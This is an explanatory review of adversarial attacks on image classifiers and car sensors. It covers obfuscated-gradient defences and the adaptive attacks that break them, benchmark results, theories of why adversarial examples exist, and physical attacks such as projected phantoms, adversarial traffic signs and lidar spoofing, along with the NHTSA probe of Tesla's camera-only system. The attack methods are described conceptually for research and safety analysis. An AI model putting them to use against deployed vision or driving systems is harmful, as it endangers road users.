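Many defences appeared to work because they disabled a particular attack without making the model more robust. For example, a system might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying a picture. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But 15 rounds to 0 and 17 rounds to 32, so a change of 2 can become a change of 32. Adversarial pictures still exist, but PGD can't use the gradient to find them.

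An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, use it to alter the picture, then test the result on the real system. If a defence adds randomness instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Researchers call an attack designed around a specific defence *adaptive*, and they say a defence that only makes the gradient useless *obfuscates* it.

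Zhang and colleagues recount how often defences against adversarial examples have been broken. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The next year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defences at a leading conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and got around them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the more recent defences they examined. To break a defence, an attacker needs to find only one method that its inventors overlooked.

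RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that adjust their own settings, to make testing less dependent on a defence's inventors. In one of the project's demonstrations, on 50 pictures, a network scored 58% under a simple PGD attack and 52% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Croce and colleagues generally exclude defences that use randomness, give zero gradients or solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because these often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

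Even AutoAttack can overestimate a network's robustness. The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three networks before and after their designers added a defence. One defence, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. Another, the stable neural ODE, adds a block that should make small disturbances die away.

| Added defence | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, lowest known score |
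|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Better attacks left each network with a lower score than it had without the defence, although all three additions had seemed to help. Attackers beat MeanSparse by replacing the added step with a smoother one when calculating gradients. For the neural ODE, part of the attack used pictures calculated on the original network, which also worked on the defended one.

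### The best results so far

The highest known scores all come from networks that underwent adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figures below are from RobustBench's ranking as of 2 April 2026. The ImageNet figures are from RobustBench's summary, which was last changed on 31 March 2025 according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Newer networks may therefore have scored higher on ImageNet.

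| Test | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Early adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The loss of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 has shrunk to about one percentage point, but the best network is much larger than the ordinary one in the table. Its training also used 300 million synthetic pictures in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from more data and computing power.

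Robey told Communications of the ACM that progress had flattened, with no significant breakthrough in five years. The CIFAR-10 ranking largely supports him. The best robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points from the 2018 network to an October 2020 network, which scored 65.87%. It rose only about 8 more points by 2024, and that record still stood in April 2026.

A network with high robust accuracy can still do badly on other kinds of degraded pictures. In another RobustBench demonstration, with 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures under heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Fog can change colour values by far more than 8/255, and in a different pattern from the attacks used in training. Adversarial training did help on average across all the kinds of corruption in that test, from noise to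 bad weather.

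## Why adversarial examples exist and whether they are misperceptions

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to adversarial examples, but it doesn't explain why changing each colour value by a few steps can change the network's label from "panda" to "gibbon". Researchers have not agreed on a cause. Three of the main explanations make testable predictions.

| Explanation | Why a small change is enough | Prediction |
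|---|---|---|
| Near-linear behaviour | Thousands of tiny changes add up when they all push the same way | One large step along the gradient should work about as well as many small ones |
| Predictive patterns | Networks rely on faint patterns that people don't use | A network that learns only from those patterns should still recognise ordinary pictures |
| High-dimensional geometry | Each class takes up so much of the space of possible images that every picture is close to it | Networks that are harder to fool should have classes that take up less of that space |

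Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly. Tiny changes to an input can add up to a large effect in a linear classifier. But the account also predicts that a single gradient step should be enough to fool a network, and PGD is more effective because it takes many small steps. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, take this as a sign that departures from linearity also matter. The linear account also doesn't settle whether a network's weights respond to, for example, a real property of cats or an accident of training.

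### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the weights respond to something real. They define a *feature* as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a score for furriness. Suppose there are two classes, dogs (y = 1) and cars (y = −1). A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

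average of y × f(x) > 0

It is also robust if this remains true when an attacker makes the most harmful allowed change δ to every picture:

average of [ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose furriness, f(x), averages 0.9 for dogs (y = 1) and −0.9 for cars (y = −1), and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. The average of y × f(x) falls only to 0.8, so the feature is robust. A faint texture might average 0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for cars. If an attacker can shift it by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2, and the texture indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training encourages a network to use both features, because both help it classify unaltered pictures.

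Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features are predictive by building a training set that looked entirely mislabelled. For example, they altered a picture of a dog slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat. People still saw a dog, but the researchers labelled the picture "cat". They did this throughout the CIFAR-10 training set, trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary pictures.

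When they chose the new labels at random, the network got 63.3% of the ordinary pictures right. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. In a harder version, they gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label. If all the dogs were labelled "horse", a network that learned what dogs look like would call real dogs horses and get them wrong. The network still scored 43.7%, so much of what it learned must have come from the faint alterations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

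Fragile features could also explain why attacks transfer from one network to another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. Attacks made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

Some adversarial examples probably exploit a flaw in one network, which Crawford and colleagues call a bug, rather than a pattern in the data. To find such examples, the researchers trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether pictures altered to fool the original also affected the copies. With changes of up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful alterations moved the copies' answers by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did.

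The team also made alterations designed not to affect the copies. Networks trained on the altered pictures with their new labels did about as well as guessing, so the alterations carried little information about the classes. Routine crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts restored the original answer for 86% of these pictures, compared with 4.5% of pictures altered by an ordinary attack.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many fragile features respond to small details that people also use to recognize things, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose.

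*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests another possible cause, *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, if a network stores three features as evenly spaced directions in a plane, the directions are 120 degrees apart, and raising one feature by 1 lowers the other two by 0.5. An attacker can therefore change a feature by changing unrelated ones.

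*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary, so this explanation adds to the others without replacing them. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects superposition to fragile features. On this account, adversarial training makes a network drop those features, which leaves fewer to pack into the same space.

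### How much of image space a class fills

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 values, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all the points in that space look like noise, and the pictures that people would recognise as cats take up very little of it. Salvatore and colleagues asked how much of it a network assigns to "cat". For each class c, they studied the set of all images x to which the network gives a probability above 90%:

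p(c | x) > 0.9

They call this set the network's *perceptual manifold* for the class. Nobody can list all its members, so they sampled it. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step until the network assigned "cat" a probability above 90%. Repeating this from new noise produced a collection of images that the network confidently classified as cats.

They then measured the number of directions in which the collection varied. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

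d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Here D is the dimension of the whole space, and each λ is the amount of variation along one of D independent directions. If a collection varies equally in two directions and not at all in the rest, d is 2. If the variation is 1 in one direction, 0.1 in another and 0 in the rest, d is about 1.2, because the weaker direction counts for less.

| Network | Dimensions of the space | Dimension of the network's classes | Dimension of natural images of a class |
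|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure of dimension, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and about 20 for natural images. It underestimates high dimensions when samples are scarce, so the real gap is probably wider. For CLIP, which matches pictures to text, a string of random letters had about as high a dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise.

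A high dimension matters because it brings a class close to everything else. Most points in a room are far from a thread stretched across it, but a sheet stretched across the same room is closer to most of them. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a simplified class shaped like an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. The squared distance from a random image to the class is roughly

(D − d) / 6 + a term that depends on the size of the ellipsoid

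With D = 3,072, the first part is about 509 when d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060. In the simulation, the total fell from about 500 to about 50. A total of 50 still corresponds to a length of about 7, which is four times the length of a change of 8/255 to every value. The simplified model therefore reproduces the trend but not the very short distances that real attacks cover.

If this explanation is right, networks that resist attacks should have lower-dimensional classes. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found that class dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to lower it. Lower-dimensional classes were also farther from random noise. The same trends appeared on ImageNet.

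Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had classes of about 250 dimensions, far more than natural images have, but samples from their lowest-dimensional classes began to resemble what people see. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the "horse", "dog" and "deer" classes had dimensions of 140, 133 and 80, and their samples were recognisable. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the dimensions ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and the samples looked like noise.

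The correlation fits the geometric explanation, but it can't establish that lower-dimensional classes make a network robust. Adversarial training could cause both independently.

The dimension and the distance from noise also partly measure the same thing. The sampling starts from noise, which varies in every direction. If a tiny adjustment is enough to make the network classify the noise as a cat, the samples are still nearly the original noise, so their measured dimension is close to 3,072.

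The 90% threshold may matter too. Robust networks typically give their correct answers a probability of 60 to 70%, while ordinary networks often give theirs at least 95%. Images that reach the threshold on a robust network are therefore unusually extreme, and may vary in fewer directions. A stronger test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional classes without using adversarial examples, then attack them.

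Salvatore and colleagues doubt that fragile features are the whole cause. They argue that robust networks would in that case ignore particular features rather than compress entire classes. But the two explanations address different questions. Fragile features explain what an attacker can add to an image of a panda to make a network label it "gibbon", and the geometry explains why a small change is enough.

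### The argument that they are misperceptions

If the alteration contains a pattern that really is typical of gibbons, it may seem unfair to call the network's answer a mistake. The argument that it is a misperception has three premises:

1. A misperception is a percept whose content is false.
2. The network's answer "gibbon" means that the picture shows a gibbon, because people labelled the training pictures.
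3. The altered picture still shows a panda, so the answer is false.

If all three are true, the network has misperceived the picture, whether or not it has any experiences.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out that an altered image is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene, so one might doubt that the picture still shows a panda. They simply assume that small changes don't affect the true class, and they treat the label people gave the original as correct. The picture's history supports this assumption, because a panda stood in front of the camera and editing the file doesn't change that.

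Elsayed and colleagues define adversarial examples by the mistake they cause, not by a difference from human judgement. If the right answer were whatever people see in the altered picture, an alteration that made everyone see a gibbon would make "gibbon" correct, and nobody could create an adversarial example for people.

Ilyas and colleagues' findings suggest a more serious objection. They describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people choose which changes count as small and which features count as meaningful. For a network trained only to be accurate, a fragile feature can be as important as a tail or ears. On this view, the network has detected a real pattern that people overlook, so it is using different evidence rather than misperceiving.

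But an answer based on a correctly detected pattern can still be false. A person can see the fins in the Müller-Lyer figure correctly and still wrongly judge the line with outward fins to be longer. Similarly, the altered picture may contain a pattern that usually goes with gibbons, but it doesn't show a gibbon.

A defender of the network could reply that "gibbon" is only our translation of an answer that really means a certain pattern is present, but then the network would almost never be wrong. Whenever it answers "gibbon", something in the picture has raised the score for that class above the others, so even its ordinary mistakes on unaltered pictures would count as true, and an accuracy test would have nothing to measure.

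The premise about labels needs revising, though. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, the training set included faintly altered pictures of dogs labelled "cat". If training labels alone fixed the meaning of an answer, the new network would be right to call such a dog a cat. But the researchers scored it on whether it could recognise real cats, so the meaning must depend partly on how people use the answers. A car company uses the answer "pedestrian" to avoid hitting people, so that answer is false when nobody is there, even if the pattern is typical of pedestrians.

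The objection also fails for the alterations that Crawford and colleagues call bugs, because those contain little or no predictive pattern for the network to detect. Even where there is a pattern, researchers dispute how real it is. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that if fragile features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, which is a harder test than predicting the labels of one dataset.

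### Whether people respond to the same changes

People may not ignore these patterns entirely. Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool ten convolutional networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the edges of its view as the human eye does. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Pixel values changed by up to 32 on a 255-point scale, which was enough to notice.

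People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. Noise can make any picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers also tested pictures to which they had added the same alteration upside down. The flipped alteration barely affected the networks, and it misled people less than the upright one did. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported this difference as 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment of this design.

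In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They picked the attacker's class more often than chance, so the alteration had biased them towards it. With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a longer look lets the brain use feedback connections, which the networks in their study lack.

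Veerabadran and colleagues, a team led from Google and Google DeepMind, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, side by side, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers asked which version looked more like a cat in some trials and more like a truck in others. If people merely preferred the clearer picture, they would choose the same one for both questions.

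People's choices instead depended on the question and tended to match the attack's intended effect. When no colour value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. A neural network that the researchers hadn't used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. Across all the alteration sizes tested, up to 16 steps, people were 5 to 7 percentage points above chance.

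A result of 52% means about two extra choices in the predicted direction for every 100 trials. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Many such small effects could still matter if someone altered pictures for a very large audience, but the experiments didn't test whether an alteration can change a real decision, such as whether to trust a politician.

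When people compared two pictures altered towards the same class, one using a vision transformer and the other a convolutional network, they chose the transformer's picture 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformer's alterations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people's choices were weakly related to the strength of those edges.

Earlier studies differed on how well people understand adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019) argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often tell what a machine will call them. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and machines was weak, and that it fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. They suspected that people had made educated guesses from superficial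 features such as colour. Many of the images in those studies had obvious patterns or distortions. Such guessing is less likely to explain the results for a change of 2 steps, although it could have contributed to those for larger changes.

The human results weaken the claim that networks detect something people can't see at all. People seem to pick up some of the same patterns but give them very little weight compared with the visible object. In the paired experiment, people could choose the more cat-like version of an omelette without believing it was a cat, so their choice wasn't a misperception. A person who sees a cat for 63 milliseconds and reports a dog comes closer to the network's mistake.

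### Robust classifiers and human categories

A classifier that resists small alterations as people do might also sort images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four highly robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". They made 1,008 such images and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Ten people judged each image.

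Each classifier agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on the images designed to target it. The design fixed the average at about 50%, because people chose between two answers and the two classifiers compared on each image always gave opposite ones. The average is therefore uninformative, but the comparison between classifiers is useful, and none of the four did better than the others. In the researchers' simulation, a classifier with human-like categories agreed with people about 86% of the time, even on images that targeted it.

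Inconsistent human answers don't explain the result. An individual's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine viewers at least 85% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers stayed close to 50%.

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. The classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, the researchers found no clear link between robust accuracy and agreement with people.

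Adversarial training only requires a classifier to give stable answers within a small distance of real photographs. It doesn't directly teach the classifier where "lion" should end and "race car" begin in the rest of image space. All 21 classifiers were robust, so the comparison can't show whether the training made them more like people than ordinary classifiers are. Earlier studies found that adversarial training improves some kinds of agreement with human and animal vision.

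An altered photograph still has a correct label, set by the object that was photographed. The generated images also lack this, since no real lion or race car was photographed to make them, so a classifier that disagrees with people about such an image hasn't clearly misperceived anything. It may still be unsuitable for a job in which people expect it to use words as they do.

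## Deceived sensors and staged scenes

An attacker needs access to the image file to change the colour values in a picture. On a road, it is usually easier to change the scene in front of a car or the signal that reaches its sensors. Even without an attacker, fog and low sun can make a car misperceive the road.

These cases differ in where the error begins. In a *staged scene*, the sensor works properly, but someone has arranged what is in front of it. If a projector casts the image of a pedestrian onto the road, the camera accurately records a person-shaped patch of light, and the error begins when the software reports a pedestrian. In *sensor spoofing*, someone sends the sensor a false signal, so the measurement is wrong. In a *natural sensor failure*, ordinary conditions such as glare spoil the measurement.

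A better sensor of the same kind would not help with a staged scene, because even a perfect camera would record a projected figure. A better sensor could help with low sun, which overwhelms real cameras. Reflections are a borderline case because a camera can accurately record a car mirrored in a shop window, although nobody staged the scene.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the direction, brightness and colour of the light that reaches it, but not the distance that light has travelled. Low sun overwhelms part of the sensor, and light scattered inside the lens can wash out the rest of the picture.

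A lidar gets the distance to a surface from the time a laser pulse takes to return:

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo returns. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface 30 metres away. A false pulse that arrives after 133 nanoseconds looks like a surface at 20 metres. Lidar works in the dark, but it can't tell a red traffic light from a green one. Fog droplets send some of the light back early, very dark surfaces return little of it, and mirror-like surfaces send it elsewhere.

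A radar does the same with radio waves. Car radars typically use a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, far longer than a fog droplet is wide, so their waves pass through fog that scatters light. Radar also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo:

Δf = 2 × v × f / c

Here f is the radar's frequency and v is the speed at which the object approaches. At 77 gigahertz, an object approaching at 20 metres a second raises the frequency by about 10,300 hertz.

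Radar captures little detail. A stopped car ahead approaches at the same speed as the bridges, signs and drain covers around it, and a coarse radar may not separate the car from them. To avoid braking for every bridge, many driver-assistance systems have ignored echoes from stationary objects, so they can also ignore a stopped car.

| Sensor | Measures directly | Cannot measure | Common natural causes of failure |
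|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Direction, brightness and colour of light | Distance | Glare, darkness, fog, dirt on the lens |
| Lidar | Distance and shape | Colour | Dense fog or dust, very dark or mirror-like surfaces |
| Radar | Distance and speed of approach | Fine shape, printed text | Clutter from stationary objects, echoes that bounce off walls |

### Projected people and altered signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested staged scenes on two commercial systems, the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera-based device that warns drivers. The Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road and stopped for a road sign that appeared for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard. The Mobileye device gave false notifications about projected signs.

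The Model X also had a forward radar, which gets no echo from a picture of a pedestrian, but the camera's detection was evidently enough to make the car brake. As a defence, Nassi and colleagues trained four small networks to assess an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings, then combined their outputs. In their tests, the combination caught 99.4% of the phantoms and never rejected a real object. Over millions of miles, a car would encounter many real objects unlike those in the tests, and rejecting even a few could be worse than braking for phantoms.

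Unlike a projected image of a person, which creates a false obstacle, a wall painted to look like open road hides a real one. Lidar helps with both because it gets echoes from the wall and none from the projected person. It helps much less with a false traffic sign, because it can detect the board beside the road but only the camera can read it.

*Adversarial* signs use patterns that make a network misread them, much like the faint changes in a digital attack. A printed pattern has to keep working as the car approaches, the sign grows in the image, and the angle and light change. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes a method that randomly varies these conditions while generating the pattern. The researchers altered speed-limit signs in ways that people were less likely to notice, without access to the target system's internals. They report that the signs consistently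 fooled a commercial car in real driving, and claim this was the first successful physical adversarial attack on a commercial classification system.

Success against one car is weak evidence that an attack will work on others, and most later studies attacked academic models instead of the systems inside cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), the first large-scale test on commercial sign recognition, found that some published attacks worked 100% of the time against certain functions of certain systems, but overall success rates were much lower than the laboratory results had suggested.

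The study identifies one likely reason, which it calls *spatial memorization*. A system with this design remembers a sign after detecting it, even if it fails to detect the sign in later frames. Suppose a car gets ten independent looks at a stop sign and an attack hides the sign in 90% of them. A laboratory test on single images would give the attack a score of 90%. If one detection is enough for the car to remember the sign, the attack has to work ten times in a row, and the chance of that is

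0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The same memory can make fake signs more dangerous. If a false stop sign fools the camera in only 10% of frames, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten frames is about 65%. Errors in successive frames are not independent, so these figures only show the direction of the effect. This effect is why a per-image score can overstate one attack and understate another. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* proposes measures of success that account for the memory.

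The low overall rate is little reassurance to the owner of a car on which an attack always works. Every car with the same software probably has the same weakness, and the attacker can choose which car to target.

### False echoes

Spoofing a sensor usually takes more equipment than printing a sign. In early experiments in 2015, Petit and colleagues blinded a Mobileye camera with light and made a lidar detect objects that were not there.

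Newer lidars are harder to deceive in this way. Some fire their pulses at slightly random times, and some give each pulse a recognisable pattern, so the sensor can reject pulses it did not send. Random timing makes it hard for an attacker to place false points accurately, because a pulse that is 67 nanoseconds early or late appears 10 metres from its intended position. A false car made of many such points breaks up into a cloud.

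In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) measured how much protection this gives. Earlier studies had concentrated on a single older lidar, but the team tested nine, old and new, with three main types of object detector. Their method for hiding real objects also worked on newer sensors. Hiding an object takes less precision than faking one, because the false signals only have to disrupt the real echoes, not form a convincing shape.

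A follow-up by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, tested the attack on a moving car rather than in a controlled setting. Their equipment could reach a car's lidar from 110 metres away. When the car was travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, the equipment hid an object from it at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres, or 1.2 seconds, from the object. The car needed roughly that distance to brake.

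The equipment had to find, follow and hit a small moving sensor, so this attack is much harder than placing a poster by the road. But the result shows that spoofing is not limited to stationary lidars in laboratories.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A natural failure needs no equipment, and it can affect every car with the same design. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether this has happened with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added *degradation detection*, software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

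NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in low visibility in October 2024, after four crash reports. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, which ended the first stage in March 2026, lists nine crashes, in which one person was killed and one injured. The person killed was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

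In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or it gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA found that in these crashes FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In these cases, the cameras produced poor images, which may be unavoidable in strong glare, and the system failed to detect the problem. NHTSA defines the alleged defect by that failure to detect. A late warning is almost useless, because a car at 65 miles an hour covers about 29 metres a second, or 73 metres in the two and a half seconds a driver might need to look up, understand the situation and start braking.

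Tesla started work on an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The effect could have been anything from an earlier alert to no crash at all, so three is an upper limit on how many crashes the update would have prevented. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

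Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the loss of vision from glare. If that means using the sensor's readings before the usual image processing, it could recover detail that the processing discards, but not detail from parts of the sensor that had already reached their maximum value. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

The second stage of the investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents, and it believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes are good evidence that the warnings sometimes fail. The public figures don't include how many miles FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust, so nobody can use them to work out its crash rate in those conditions or compare it with that of human drivers.

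In July 2026 the regulator sent Tesla a list of 24 requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as dust in the air. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. Several requests concern the balance between missed warnings and false ones:

- Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants the reasons and any studies of the effect on drivers.
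- NHTSA asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases.
- It asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how long the system takes to recognise the others and alert the driver.

Tesla has a reason to limit false warnings, because drivers soon ignore an alarm that sounds whenever the sun is low. But a quieter alert is also easier to miss when the problem is real. In the letter, NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's public statements match these limits on what the system can do. One such statement is a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

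Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The letter does not reveal what the document contains. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or consisted of Tesla's requests for redaction.

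Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the individual crashes. The investigation is in the last stage before NHTSA either closes the case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). NHTSA had apparently done neither by mid-October. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash on 13 October 2026, lists no later decision in this investigation.

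### Whether more sensors solve the problem

The obvious remedy is to add a sensor that fails under different conditions. Combining readings from several sensors is called *sensor fusion*. Its benefit depends on how often the sensors fail together:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles. If their failures are independent, the lidar misses 1% of the obstacles that the camera misses, so both miss 0.01% of all obstacles. Now suppose a shared cause, such as thick dust, blinds both in 0.5% of scenes. They then both miss at least 0.5% of obstacles, 50 times as many. If each sensor still misses 1% overall, the lidar misses about half of the obstacles that the camera misses. Adding a third sensor that the dust also blinds leaves the joint miss rate at 0.5% or more.

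Differences in how the sensors fail matter more than the number of sensors. Cameras and lidars both use light, so dense fog or dust affects both, though not always equally. Fog has little effect on radar, but Jalopnik overstates the case when it argues that low visibility has little effect on lidar too. Snow or mud can cover several sensors at once, and a power fault can switch them all off.

Sensors can also share software flaws. If the networks that process camera and lidar data were both trained on scenes without overturned lorries, both may fail to recognise one. In the Tempe crash, the Uber test car detected the woman in good time, but its software discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, a fault that more sensors would not have fixed.

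Engineers therefore have to measure the joint miss rate by testing the sensors on the same scenes and counting joint misses, rather than by multiplying the separate miss rates. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 independent scenes, each containing an obstacle, with no joint misses. Fog, glare and dust must appear in those scenes as often as they occur on the road, or the test will underrepresent the conditions that make sensors fail together.

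Fusion also needs a rule for what to do when the sensors disagree. The table below assumes that each sensor misses 1% of obstacles, raises a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes and fails independently of the other.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms in clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 1% | 1% |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Brake only if both report one | 1.99% | 0.01% |

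If either sensor can trigger the brakes, an attacker can stop the car by projecting an image of a pedestrian. If both must agree, an attacker can make the car ignore an obstacle by hiding it from one sensor. Real systems usually follow more flexible rules, but they still need a way to weight each sensor when the sensors disagree.

Low sun can dazzle both a driver-assistance system's cameras and the driver who is supposed to notice when they fail. It may also disable the system's check on the driver, because people often put on sunglasses in glare. Tesla uses a cabin camera to see whether the driver is watching the road, but according to Digital Trends, its owner's manual warns that this monitoring does not activate when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes.

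### The case for using only cameras

Musk defended the removal of radar with two arguments, which Jalopnik quotes. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more error than information. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks are the way to a general solution.

The argument about noise can be right for a particular car. Suppose the camera's estimate of the distance to a vehicle is typically wrong by 1 metre and the radar's by 4 metres, with independent errors. A plain average of the two is typically wrong by about 2.1 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. But a system can give each sensor a weight that reflects its accuracy:

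weight of a sensor = (1 / σ²) / (sum of 1 / σ² over all sensors)

Here σ is the sensor's typical error. The camera gets 94% of the weight and the radar 6%, and the combined error is 0.97 metres, slightly lower than the camera's alone. So a noisy radar need not make the result worse if the system has an accurate estimate of the radar's error, although in clear weather the radar may add too little to justify its cost.

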